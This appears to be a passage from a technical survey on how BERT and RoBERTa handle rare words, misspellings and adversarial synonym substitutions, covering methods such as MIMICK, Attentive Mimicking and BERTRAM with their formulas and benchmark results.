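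The search took its words from BERT's vocabulary, so each had its own input embedding and the tokenizer did not need to split it. The word "online" repeatedly misled classifiers into labeling business news as technology. The word is neither rare nor hard for BERT to represent. The classifiers have learned to give it too much weight, and a better vector for it would not correct that.

Training also helped when Xu and colleagues added texts with single-word changes to the training data, some random and some chosen to raise the classifier's error. Their search then succeeded on 34% of AG's News items, down from 83%, and on 62% of film reviews, down from 94%, while accuracy on clean text barely changed.

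### Success rates without a working classifier

A 2025 comparison shows that a success rate can be misleading on its own. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler succeeded in 93.75% of its attacks on BERT, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a Google model that generates text, never succeeded. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient.

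But their BERT classifier got only 48 of 100 unaltered SST-2 sentences right. A coin would be expected to get 50, and a properly fine-tuned BERT base gets more than 90. The searches skip items that the classifier already gets wrong, so TextFooler tried the other 48 and changed the answer on 45. Accuracy after substitution follows from the two rates:

accuracy after substitution = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate) = 48% × 0.0625 = 3%

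A classifier with 48% accuracy has evidently not learned the task, perhaps because nobody fine-tuned it. If its two labels have nearly equal probabilities, any small change to the text can change its prediction, so the success rate doesn't show how a working BERT classifier handles synonyms.

The evidence for RoBERTa is weaker still. Gidatkar and colleagues tested it on question answering instead of sentiment, using BERT-Attack instead of TextFooler. RoBERTa answered only 7 of 20 questions correctly, so the attack could be tried on only those seven. Even if the true success rate were 35%, seven failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. They also report RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another.

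Flan-T5 also started from a clean accuracy of only 35%, and it was not perfectly resistant in tests where its clean accuracy was higher. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), adversarial substitution lowered the accuracy of a Flan-T5 model of about the same size from 87.8% to 10.0%, and that of an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 91.2% to 31.0%. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler's substitutions lowered BERT's accuracy on one dataset from 78.0% to 26.0%, an attack success rate of 67%.

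## Learning a vector for a rare word from its spelling and its contexts

BERT's layers process whatever vectors they receive, so BERT can use a better vector for "meliorate" without retraining. A separate program can compute that vector and replace the vectors of the word's pieces with it. The layers can use the new vector only if it resembles the ones BERT learned during pretraining, so researchers usually train the program to reproduce the vectors of frequent words, which are already good, and then apply it to rare words.

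### Copying vectors from spelling alone

Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2017), in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs*, called this approach mimicking. They published it a year before BERT, for older models that look up whole words in a table. Their table covered the 100,000 most frequent words of a language, with 64 numbers for each, and all other words shared one "unknown" vector. Their network, MIMICK, processes a word's letters one at a time, once from each end, and converts the results into a vector f(w). Training brings f(w) close to the word's known vector e_w by minimising the squared distance between them:

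L = ‖f(w) − e_w‖²

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. If the known vector were (1, 2) and the network produced (0, 4), the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5. Training requires only the table, not the text used to build it, and the trained network can produce a vector for any string of letters.

To check these vectors, Pinter and colleagues looked up the known words closest to them. For the typo "corssing", the closest were "slicing", "swaying", "pounding" and "grasping". "Crossing" is not on the list, so the network seems to have recognised little more than a verb ending in "-ing", though Pinter and colleagues count this as robustness to typos. "Lawnmower" was near "bookmaker", "postman" and "hairdresser". Pinter and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't learn meaning well, which they expected because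 its training includes no contexts. This is a serious weakness for classification, since "tedious" and "hilarious" have the same ending but opposite effects on a film review's label.

### Adding the sentences around the word

*Learning Semantic Representations for Novel Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2018) gives three examples that show why a program needs both spelling and context. The sentence "We should write no one off as being unemployable" reveals little about what "unemployable" means, but the parts "un", "employ" and "able" are enough to work it out. The spelling of "cardigan" is no help, but the word can be understood from a sentence describing a knitted jacket with buttons. "Pomelo" resembles "pomegranate" and "melon", and in the example it occurs near "grapefruit". Together, these weak clues suggest a fruit.

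Their form-context model computes one vector from the spelling and another from the contexts, then combines them. For the spelling, it cuts the word into overlapping strings of letters called n-grams. With lengths of two and three, "pomelo" contains "po", "om", "me", "el", "lo", "pom", "ome", "mel" and "elo", plus a few strings that include a marker for the start or end of the word. In their experiments the strings were three to five characters long. Each string s has its own vector e(s), which the model learns during training, and the spelling vector is their average:

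v_form = (1/|S_w|) · Σ e(s)

Here S_w is the collection of strings in the word w, and |S_w| is the number of strings. Because the strings overlap, the model does not have to cut the word at particular points, which BERT's tokenizer must do.

The context vector, v_context, is the average of the known vectors of all the words in the sentences that contain w. The model multiplies it by a learned matrix A, which helps to filter out words such as "the" and "of". The last step is a weighted sum:

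v = α · A · v_context + (1 − α) · v_form

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a component called a gate calculates it separately for each word:

α = σ(u · [v_context; v_form] + b)

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. The vector u and the number b are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If α is close to 1, the result depends mostly on the context, and if it is close to 0, mostly on the spelling. Training minimises the same squared distance as in MIMICK, using words that occur at least 100 times in a Wikipedia corpus, each with 20 randomly chosen sentences.

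Schick and Schütze tested the model on 300 words it had not been trained on, giving it one defining sentence from Wikipedia for each. For each test word, they ranked all 259,376 words in the table by how similar their vectors were to the one the model computed, and noted the rank of the correct word.

| Evidence | Median rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling only | 404.5 | 0.130 |
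| Context only | 184 | 0.066 |
| Both, with one fixed weight | 55 | 0.162 |
| Both, with a gate | 49 | 0.175 |

Spelling alone gives very good vectors for words with familiar parts and useless ones for most others, so its mean reciprocal rank is high but its median rank is poor. Context alone usually finds the right subject area but seldom the exact word. For "spies", the spelling vector was closest to "pies" and "cakes", and the context vector to "espionage". For "hygiene", the spelling vector was good, but the vector from the defining sentence was close to "Hygieia" and "goddess". Most of the improvement comes from combining the two sources, and the gate adds only a little more.

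The gate's weight on the context, α, averaged 0.20 and never exceeded 0.41. Schick and Schütze conclude that the model always relies substantially on spelling. The low values may overstate the role of spelling, because the matrix A can enlarge the context vector and so give the context a large effect even when α is small. Differences in α between words are easier to interpret. The lowest values went to place names such as Banbury and Highbury, whose endings are typical of place names, and some of the highest went to words like "snooker" and "slang".

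Most sentences that contain a rare word don't define it, and those that do are unusually good evidence of its meaning. With random Wikipedia sentences, the spelling vector alone did better than the combination of spelling and context until each word had about 32 contexts. The test favours spelling because it contains many words such as "friendships" and "unannounced", but averaging in uninformative sentences also dilutes the useful ones.

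### Giving more weight to contexts that agree

Attentive Mimicking, which Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Attentive Mimicking*, built on the form-context model, gives some contexts more weight than others. Suppose six of a word's ten contexts mention sports and the other four have nothing in common. The word probably has to do with sports, so the six are better evidence of its meaning. The method therefore measures how similar each context is to all the others. If v_C is the average vector of the words in context C, the similarity of two contexts is

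s(C_1, C_2) = (M · v_C1) · (M · v_C2) / √d

where M is a learned matrix and d is the length of the vectors. The weight of a context is its total similarity to all the contexts, divided by a constant Z that makes the weights add up to 1:

ρ(C) = (1/Z) · Σ s(C, C_i)

Suppose that in the sports example each context has a similarity of 1 to itself, two sports contexts have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. A sports context then has a total of 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.8, and each of the others has 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The ten totals add up to 46, so each sports context gets a weight of 12.6% and each other context gets 6.1%. The six sports contexts make up 76% of the average instead of 60%.

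This is a majority vote, so if a word has two meanings, the contexts for the more common meaning get more weight. The vote also helps little with the rarest words. A single context always has a weight of 1, and two contexts are equally similar to each other, so their similarity can't show which is better.

One test used invented words, including "petfel", meaning a blend of saxophone and harmonica. Of its four contexts, the one that mentions "assorted instruments" and "wind chimes" received the highest weight, 0.31. A sentence doubting whether anyone would play a petfel like that again received the lowest, 0.19. Equal weights would have been 0.25 each. Across all the invented words, weighting contexts this way instead of equally raised the correlation with human judgements of similarity from 0.337 to 0.342 with two contexts per word, and from 0.422 to 0.436 with six.

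The weighting helped about as little when Schick and Schütze took frequent words and hid all but a few of their occurrences. With four occurrences left, the vectors from Attentive Mimicking had an average cosine similarity of 0.496 to the vectors learned from the full corpus, compared with 0.491 without the weighting and 0.309 for ordinary training on the same four occurrences. With 64 occurrences, ordinary training did better, reaching 0.667 compared with 0.602 for Attentive Mimicking. Once a word has occurred a few dozen times, it is better to keep the vector from ordinary training.

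### One vector for a word that BERT splits

Mimicking requires known vectors to copy. The older tables had one for every frequent word, but BERT has none for the many common words that its tokenizer splits, such as "lamb". Training only on words with their own entries would leave out many frequent words, particularly the longer ones with several parts, which would be the most useful for learning about spelling.

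Schick and Schütze filled this gap in *Rare Words* with a procedure called one-token approximation. It searches for a single vector that affects the neighbouring words in the same way as the pieces do. For "lamb", the procedure puts a random word on each side, say "river" and "seven", and runs the sequence through BERT twice, once with its pieces, "la" and "##mb", in the middle and once with a trial vector v in their place. It then compares the vectors that BERT computes for the surrounding tokens in the two runs, and adjusts v to reduce the difference:

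OTA(w) = argmin_v Σ_c Σ_l Σ_i ‖h_i^l(c, pieces of w) − h_i^l(c, v)‖²

The sums run over the contexts c, BERT's layers l and the positions i of the surrounding tokens. The vector at position i after layer l is h_i^l. The comparison leaves out the positions of the word itself, because "lamb" takes up two positions in one run and one in the other. The procedure starts the trial vector as zeros and adjusts it 4,000 times, keeping BERT's own parameters fixed.

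To choose these settings, Schick and Schütze applied the procedure to 1,000 words in BERT's vocabulary, so that they could compare the results with the true vectors. Random neighbours gave better results than an otherwise empty sentence. They then used fitted vectors for the keywords that BERT splits into pieces in WNLaMPro, their fill-in-the-gap test of how well BERT has learned a word. BERT did almost as well with these vectors as with the original pieces, and much better than with the first piece's vector, the last piece's vector or the average of all the pieces' vectors.

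One-token approximation reproduces the effect of a word's pieces in BERT, so a fitted vector for "salsify" would represent the word as poorly as its pieces do. Schick and Schütze therefore used the method only to make training targets for words that occur at least 100 times, which BERT has had a chance to learn.

### Attentive Mimicking inside BERT

With these targets, Schick and Schütze could train Attentive Mimicking to produce input embeddings for BERT. In early trials the model relied heavily on spelling, so they made a second version that uses at least eight contexts per training word and randomly drops 10% of the letter strings. On the development part of WNLaMPro, these changes raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.253 to 0.276 after ten passes through the training data.

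They also measured how much each component contributes. The score was 0.220 without one-token approximation, when only words with their own entries served as targets, 0.225 without context, and 0.133 without spelling. Spelling therefore seems to matter far more than context, but this is partly due to the test, because almost half of the rare keywords in WNLaMPro are misspellings of frequent words, for which the letters provide nearly all the evidence.

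Attentive Mimicking helped most on these misspellings, raising BERT base's mean reciprocal rank from 0.020 to 0.254 and BERT large's from 0.062 to 0.261. Overlapping letter strings explain much of this improvement. "Resigntaion" and "resignation" each contain 30 strings of three to five characters, counting the start and end markers, and share 15 of them. The average of the misspelling's string vectors can therefore be close to the vector for "resignation". With the learned vector, BERT's top predictions for the intended word were "resignation", "resign", "resigned" and "resigning", instead of unrelated words such as "king".

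For correctly spelled rare words, the gains were smaller and uneven. BERT base improved from 0.149 to 0.449 on opposites, from 0.147 to 0.213 on members of the same category, and from 0.276 to 0.300 on broader categories. The large gain on opposites comes from only 41 adjectives. Weighted by item count, the average for correctly spelled rare words rose from 0.195 to 0.248. The average for the whole rare band rose more, from 0.112 to 0.251, but misspellings account for about 80% of that increase.

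Results got worse when the learned vectors replaced BERT's own vectors for frequent words. For broader categories, BERT base's score on frequent keywords fell from 0.416 to 0.377. Schick and Schütze recommend using the learned vectors only for rare words, which is possible because these vectors are trained to be compatible with BERT's own.

### BERTRAM: letting spelling and context interact

Attentive Mimicking still has two weaknesses. It averages the words of a context, so it ignores their order and can't distinguish "trousers and other washables" from "washables and other trousers". It also computes the spelling and context vectors separately and combines them only at the end, so neither can affect how the model processes the other. BERTRAM, short for "BERT for Attentive Mimicking", addresses both by having a pretrained BERT process the contexts. Schick and Schütze tried three ways of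 doing this.

In the SHALLOW variant, a mask token replaces the rare word in the sentence, and BERT's contextual representation at that position becomes the context vector. This uses BERT for the task it was trained on, predicting missing words. A gate then combines the context vector with the spelling vector, as in the form-context model. Unlike that model, SHALLOW takes word order into account, but it still processes spelling and context separately until the gate combines them.

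The REPLACE variant puts the spelling vector in the rare word's position in the sentence. BERT's layers mix it with the other words, and the output at that position combines evidence from spelling and context, so no gate is needed. Schick and Schütze expected this to work because BERT's pretraining sometimes required it to predict a word that was left unchanged in the input.

The ADD variant keeps the mask token in the gap and puts the spelling vector before the sentence, followed by a colon. The input then looks like a dictionary entry, and Schick and Schütze assumed that such entries were common in BERT's pretraining data. The result is again the output at the mask token, so this variant has no gate either.

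Take the word "washables", which replaced "laundry" in one of the rarified MNLI items, and the context "other washables such as trousers". The ADD variant processes it as follows:

1. It averages the vectors of the word's letter strings, among them "wash" and "able", to get the spelling vector.
2. It builds a sequence from the spelling vector, a colon, "other", a mask token, "such", "as", "trousers" and the rest of the sentence.
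3. BERT's layers process the sequence. At the mask token, self-attention can draw on the spelling vector and on "such as trousers" in every layer.
4. It takes BERT's final vector h at the mask token and computes A · h + b, where A is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. This converts the output of BERT's last layer into something that can serve as an input embedding.
5. It repeats these steps for every other sentence that contains "washables" and combines the results with the weights from Attentive Mimicking.

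The sentence alone would fit "clothes", "garments" or "items" equally well, and the letters of "washables" alone could suggest something to do with washing, perhaps a detergent. In the SHALLOW variant, the gate can only blend these two guesses. In the ADD variant, the letters can affect which words BERT treats as likely for the gap, and the sentence can affect how BERT interprets the letters. The finished vector then replaces the pieces of "washables" in the input to a classifier or other model.

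### Training in three stages

BERTRAM learns by mimicking, with the same squared distance and with one-token approximations as targets for frequent words that BERT splits. Training everything at once would be expensive, because a word with 20 contexts requires as much computation as 20 ordinary examples. Schick and Schütze therefore divided the training into three stages:

- The first trains only the context part, always in the SHALLOW form. It adjusts A, b and the weighting of contexts, in five passes over the data for BERT base and three for RoBERTa large.
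- The second trains only the vectors of the letter strings, in 20 passes and without running BERT at all.
- The third combines the two parts and trains them together for three passes. Only this stage has to be repeated for each variant.

Schick and Schütze kept the pretrained BERT inside BERTRAM fixed throughout training. This saved time and, to their surprise, gave slightly better results than training BERT too. For the ADD variant, they found it helpful to fix the letter strings' vectors as well in the third stage, which then adjusts only A, b and the weighting of contexts. Because BERT is fixed, any interaction between spelling and context in its layers must come from abilities it acquired in pretraining.

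BERTRAM was trained on the Westbury Wikipedia Corpus, which also determines WNLaMPro's frequency bands. The corpus is less than a third the size of BERT's pretraining text and about a thirtieth the size of RoBERTa's. For a word that occurs five times in it, BERTRAM has five sentences to learn from, while RoBERTa may have had more than a hundred. This disadvantage is limited to evidence about particular words, because BERTRAM also contains a copy of the pretrained model.

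### Scores on WNLaMPro

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for rare keywords (fewer than 10 occurrences) and medium ones (10 to 99).

| Model | Rare | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.112 | 0.234 |
| with Attentive Mimicking | 0.251 | 0.267 |
| with BERTRAM, SHALLOW | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| with BERTRAM, REPLACE | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| with BERTRAM, ADD | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.270 | 0.275 |
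| with BERTRAM, ADD | 0.306 | 0.323 |
| BERT large | 0.143 | 0.264 |

Using BERT to process the contexts did not help by itself, since the SHALLOW variant did no better than Attentive Mimicking, which only averages words. REPLACE did much worse, and on medium words it fell below unmodified BERT. Schick and Schütze don't explain why. Perhaps much of the spelling information is lost because it has to pass through all of BERT's layers, with no gate to bring it in at the end. But ADD also passes the spelling through every layer without a gate, so the position of the spelling vector evidently matters a lot.

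The ADD variant's advantage is largest for medium words. It scores 0.367 on them, slightly above the roughly 0.35 that BERT base averages on frequent keywords without help. For rare words it is only 0.018 ahead of Attentive Mimicking. The advantage is probably larger for medium words because they have at least ten contexts, and a better way of processing contexts helps more when there are more of them. Many of the rare keywords are misspellings, which have few contexts. Schick and Schütze didn't publish separate BERTRAM scores for misspellings, so it isn't clear whether the ADD variant recognises them better than Attentive Mimicking does.

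RoBERTa gained less than BERT, 0.036 on rare words and 0.048 on medium-frequency ones, as one would expect from a model trained on far more text. Schick and Schütze chose the ADD variant for all their later experiments based on these WNLaMPro scores.

### Learning new words since BERTRAM

A vector can be close to its target and still have the wrong effect, because squared distance counts every difference between two vectors equally, whether or not it affects the model's output. Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) therefore trained *CoLLEGe* mostly by having a generative model use its vectors to predict the text of a passage containing the new word. Like BERTRAM, CoLLEGe makes its vectors from other sentences containing the word, which a frozen model of BERT's type processes with the word masked. It converts the result into two vectors for the generative model, one for processing the word and one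 for producing it. It doesn't use the word's spelling.

Teehan and colleagues tested CoLLEGe on fill-in-the-blank questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. It answered 35.0% correctly with one example sentence per word and 44.5% with four. The same language model got 13.9% and 21.8% right when it received the example sentences in its prompt instead. The words in these questions are difficult but correctly spelled, and a program that ignores letters could connect "ansers" with "answers" only through the sentences around it.

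Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) don't compute a separate vector for each new word. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, they replace every new word with the same placeholder and train the model to continue a list of sentences that use it, such as "Susie learned to [placeholder] last winter". The word's meaning is then represented only in the contextual representations that the model computes from the examples. In Llama-3 8B, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, they trained only the embeddings of the placeholder and a separator. This raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 87% on a test of matching a new sentence with the right one of four unknown words, each represented by four examples. Sentences about the same subject are easy to match, so part of this score may reflect the subject rather than the word. On a test of whether a word was, for example, a noun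 or a verb, where the subject didn't help, accuracy rose from 64% to 83%.

Current generative models can also use a word's context without any such training. In October 2026, *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean words. The 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 11.1% of the words that had appeared after their training data ended when given only the word, and 31.2% when also given one sentence using it. Context thus contributed more than spelling, but the spelling of these words is often unhelpful. For instance, a Korean expression for a sudden awkward silence keeps one syllable from each of three words.

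*Token Distillation*, by Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), describes a method similar to one-token approximation. It also fits one vector to have the same effect on other tokens as a word's pieces, but it uses up to 25 real text snippets per word instead of random neighbours, and normally compares only the last layer. On medical questions, eight models averaged 66.5% accuracy with the original pieces, 64.6% with the fitted vectors, and 60.8% with the average of the pieces' vectors. On the three models that allowed a comparison, the method also did slightly better than ZeTT, a network trained in advance to predict such vectors. *Defragmenting Language Models*, a 2026 paper on vocabulary expansion, places ZeTT in the same line of work as MIMICK.

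Dobler and colleagues, however, add words to a model's vocabulary for a different purpose, mainly to shorten its input, which saves computation. They aim to match how the model already handles each word's pieces. If the model represents a word poorly, their method would reproduce the error, as one-token approximation does. Simpler methods of adding words also remain in use. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) expands a vocabulary from about 65,000 to 125,000 entries and starts each new vector as the plain average of its pieces' vectors.

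## How much accuracy the learned vectors restore

On the rarified datasets, where rare synonyms and misspellings replace the words that decide the label, BERTRAM's vectors raise BERT base's accuracy by 6 to 25 percentage points, recovering 15% to 49% of the accuracy lost to the replacements. RoBERTa large gains 4 to 11 points. These figures are for the best variant on each dataset. The gain depends on how the vector is fed into the model and which sentences are used to build it.

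### Replacing the pieces or adding to them

Schick and Schütze inserted the learned vectors in two ways. The first replaces the input embeddings of a word's pieces with the learned vector, so "histrion" takes up a single position in the input. The second keeps the pieces and adds a slash and the learned vector after them, so the classifier processes something like "histrion / histrion", with the first copy in pieces and the second as one vector.

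They expected the slash to work because, in BERT's pretraining text, it often separates two forms of a word ("useable / usable") or two closely related terms ("company / organization"). BERT should therefore be able to treat both sides as names for the same thing. Its layers can also draw on information that only the pieces or only the learned vector contains. Fine-tuning on doubled words had also prepared the classifier for such pairs.

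*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) supports this reasoning with a test on names. It gave BERT base learned vectors for people, places and other entities. BERT then completed factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". Its first answer was right 29.2% of the time when the name was split into pieces, 29.1% when the learned vector replaced the pieces, and 36.2% when it saw both, separated by a slash. The pieces sometimes give the answer away, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", and replacing them removes that clue. They can also mislead BERT, which answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, until the learned vector corrected the answer to "French".

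When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions in which a name hinted at the answer, BERT scored 20.2% with the word pieces alone, 28.2% with the learned vector alone, and 31.1% with both, joined by a slash. BERT had no extra training with slashes, so it must have learned to use them in pretraining. Schütze worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication. The test also used names, which differ from rare synonyms.

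### Using the test texts as contexts

BERTRAM normally makes a word's vector from all the sentences containing it in a Wikipedia corpus and a collection of books. In an in-domain variant, Schick and Schütze also used the unlabeled test-set texts as contexts. This added at most three contexts for more than 90% of the rare words.

They did this because a classifier in use will process words that were rare or absent in its training data, and its operator can collect the incoming texts. BERTRAM can use those texts as contexts without labels or further training, whereas a classifier that has already been fine-tuned has no simple way to use unlabelled texts.

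The in-domain scores therefore assume that the operator has collected the test texts before classifying them. Schick and Schütze concede that this gives BERTRAM a slight advantage, and they also report scores without it. A fairer comparison would let BERT train on the same texts before fine-tuning.

The added contexts also suit the test unusually well. In the test set, "histrion" appears only where the original writer used a common word such as "actor". The added contexts also come from that common word, so they show "histrion" used exactly as the test requires. In real sentences, a rare word might have another sense or a different tone.

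### The scores

The table compares BERTRAM with three earlier methods. MIMICK builds a word's vector only from its letters. A La Carte uses only the word's contexts, averaging the vectors of the words in them and multiplying the average by a learned matrix. Attentive Mimicking, BERTRAM's predecessor, uses both letters and contexts. All three replace the word's pieces with the new vector, except that A La Carte keeps the pieces when a word has no contexts. The figures are BERT base's accuracy in percent.

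| Test items | BERT alone | MIMICK | A La Carte | Attentive Mimicking | BERTRAM, replacing the pieces | BERTRAM, slash | BERTRAM, slash and in-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 50.5 | 37.2 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| MNLI, misspellings | 49.1 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| MNLI, synonyms | 53.4 | 38.7 | 46.1 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| AG's News, all | 56.5 | 45.3 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
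| AG's News, misspellings | 54.8 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| AG's News, synonyms | 61.9 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| DBPedia, all | 49.3 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 74.2 |
| DBPedia, misspellings | 46.0 | 35.8 | 48.7 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 74.8 |
| DBPedia, synonyms | 57.6 | 41.1 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 76.7 |

RoBERTa large's scores are for different test items, so they can't be compared with BERT's.

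| Test items | RoBERTa alone | BERTRAM, slash | BERTRAM, slash and in-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 67.3 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| MNLI, misspellings | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| MNLI, synonyms | 68.4 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| AG's News, all | 63.7 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| AG's News, misspellings | 68.1 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| AG's News, synonyms | 65.7 | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| DBPedia, all | 65.5 | 71.9 | 76.0 |
| DBPedia, misspellings | 67.3 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
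| DBPedia, synonyms | 66.6 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

BERTRAM improves on Attentive Mimicking's accuracy fairly evenly, by 2.4 points on MNLI, 3.2 on AG's News and 3.5 on DBPedia. Attentive Mimicking, which also learns vectors from spelling and context, improves on BERT much less evenly, by 11.4 points on DBPedia but only 0.4 on MNLI. One reason may be that DBPedia's items come from Wikipedia, as do many of the contexts used to learn the vectors. Another may be that telling an artist from a village, as DBPedia requires, takes only a rough idea of a word's meaning, while an MNLI label can depend on the exact meaning.

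For BERT, in-domain texts add 8.5 points on DBPedia and 3.4 on MNLI, but lower the score on AG's News by 0.4. The gain on DBPedia doesn't require the slash. In an earlier version of the paper, Schick and Schütze tested a slightly different BERTRAM on the same items. When the learned vectors replaced the pieces, in-domain texts raised accuracy on DBPedia from 63.7% to 73.2%.

### How much of the gap closes

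Both models scored 100% before the substitution, so the share of the lost accuracy that a method restores is

share restored = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (100% − old accuracy)

For BERT on MNLI, the best variant restores (59.8 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5), or 19%. The other shares are as follows.

| | MNLI | AG's News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, slash only | 12% | 15% | 32% |
| BERT base, best variant | 19% | 15% | 49% |
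| RoBERTa large, slash only | 9% | 2% | 19% |
| RoBERTa large, best variant | 13% | 12% | 30% |

The learned vectors restore at most a third of the lost accuracy on any dataset, or at most half when the test texts are included as extra contexts.

These shares may be too low, because some substitutions change the meaning and make the original label wrong. If a careful reader could agree with just 90% of the labels, the best variant would still restore only 24% of BERT's recoverable loss on MNLI and 19% on AG's News, but 61% on DBPedia.

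### Why spelling alone made BERT worse

MIMICK lowered BERT's accuracy on all three datasets and in every subset. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 37.2%. Schick and Schütze don't explain this result.

The first is that MIMICK's vectors replace BERT's word pieces, which contain enough information for BERT to label about half of the altered items correctly. Replacing them with a vector that contains less information lowers accuracy.

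Spelling also reveals little about the meaning of many rare words. Vectors made from spelling have done well in older tests, but Van Hautte, Emerson and Rei (2019) found in *Bad Form* that many of the test words had close relatives with known vectors, such as "wanderer" for "wanderers". In one test, more than half of the words had another word with the same stem among their two nearest neighbours. In another, averaging the vectors of words with the same stem gave a median rank of 2 for the right word, compared with 49 for the form-context model, which uses both spelling and context. A word like "histrion" has few such relatives, and they are rare too.

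This doesn't explain why MIMICK also failed on misspellings, where the letters nearly identify the word. It lowered accuracy on the misspelling subset of MNLI from 49.1% to 38.2%. Letters alone can produce useful vectors for BERT. Schick and Schütze found that Attentive Mimicking still did fairly well without any contexts on WNLaMPro, the fill-in-the-gap test of rare words. Attentive Mimicking splits a word into overlapping letter strings, many of which survive a typo, whereas MIMICK processes the letters in sequence.

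Schick and Schütze also ran MIMICK with its default settings. MIMICK was designed for vectors of 64 numbers, but BERT base uses 768, so the copies may have been poor. Training it to minimise squared distance makes this worse, because it favours an average when the evidence is unclear. If the letters fit two words equally well, and those words have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output with the lowest expected error is (1, 1), which may not resemble any word's vector.

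BERT works poorly with vectors unlike its own. Poerner and colleagues had it classify the relation between two entities in a sentence. It labelled 85.5% of the examples correctly when given the entities' names in pieces, and 87.3% when given entity vectors converted to match its own vectors instead. When the entity vectors were not converted, it labelled only 77.5% correctly, even though fine-tuning could have adapted its layers to them.

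Adapting the layers more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem either. In *Learning to Look Inside*, Pinter, Dredze and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining several models on tweets, replacing the pieces of split words with vectors made from letters. They then tested how well the models predicted which of 20 emoji a tweet had contained. Unmodified RoBERTa scored 39.5. The extra tweets alone raised its score to 42.8, but with letter-based vectors for most split words it scored only 33.1.

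The emoji result needs some caution because Twitter doubled its length limit during the period the test tweets come from. On validation tweets from the earlier period, the letter-based vectors raised RoBERTa's score from 25.1 to 26.8, but using the extra tweets alone raised it slightly more, to 27.0. Pinter and colleagues conclude that such vectors help more with judgements about single words than with classifying whole texts. Even for single words, the benefit varied. When the task was to recognise names in online posts, GPT-2's score rose from 28.4 to 34.9, while RoBERTa's fell from 46.2 to 43.9.

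### Misspellings and synonyms

Whether BERTRAM helps more with misspellings or with synonyms depends on the dataset, the model and the contexts. The table lists the gains over the unmodified models in percentage points, first for the misspelling subset, then the synonym subset.

| | MNLI | AG's News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, slash only | 6.2 / 5.2 | 8.5 / 3.4 | 21.3 / 9.6 |
| BERT base, slash and in-domain texts | 8.2 / 9.3 | 7.3 / 4.7 | 28.8 / 19.1 |
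| RoBERTa large, slash only | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.3 / −0.8 | 6.5 / 7.3 |
| RoBERTa large, slash and in-domain texts | 3.2 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 11.5 / 10.7 |

On AG's News and DBPedia, the learned vectors improve BERT's accuracy much more for misspellings than for synonyms. BERT's accuracy on DBPedia was originally 11.6 points lower on the misspelling subset than on the synonym subset, but with the slash variant it is the same on both. On MNLI the two gains are close, and with in-domain texts the gain is slightly larger for synonyms. For RoBERTa, which had no particular weakness with misspellings, neither kind of alteration shows a consistently larger gain. Items with both kinds count towards both subsets, so the real differences may be larger.

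In-domain texts raise accuracy more for synonyms than for misspellings in five of the six comparisons. For BERT on MNLI, they add 4.1 points on the synonym subset and 2.0 on the misspelling subset. The letters of a misspelling identify the intended word fairly well, so another sentence adds little. A word also has far more possible misspellings than rare synonyms, so any one misspelling probably occurs in fewer test items.

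On AG's News, the in-domain texts even lowered BERT's accuracy on misspellings, by 1.2 points. Accuracy also fell in the earlier version of the paper, with and without the slash. This may be because the test selects texts that the classifier mislabels when a mask hides the decisive words. BERTRAM also masks the rare word when it processes a context, so a test text used as a context may pull the word's vector towards the wrong topic. If a misspelling has few other contexts, nothing offsets this. Nobody has tested this explanation, and on the other two datasets any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

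### RoBERTa needs its own pieces

BERT is more accurate on all three datasets when BERTRAM's vectors replace its pieces, but RoBERTa's accuracy falls by 5.6 points on MNLI, 7.4 on AG's News and 2.1 on DBPedia. RoBERTa gains only with the slash, which keeps the pieces, and without in-domain texts that gain is just 0.9 points on AG's News.

Schick and Schütze attribute this to the amount of pretraining text. BERTRAM's contexts in these tests come from about 1.8 billion words, so a word with 50 contexts would have occurred roughly 90 times in BERT's pretraining text and 900 times in RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's pieces might therefore contain more information than a vector from BERTRAM.

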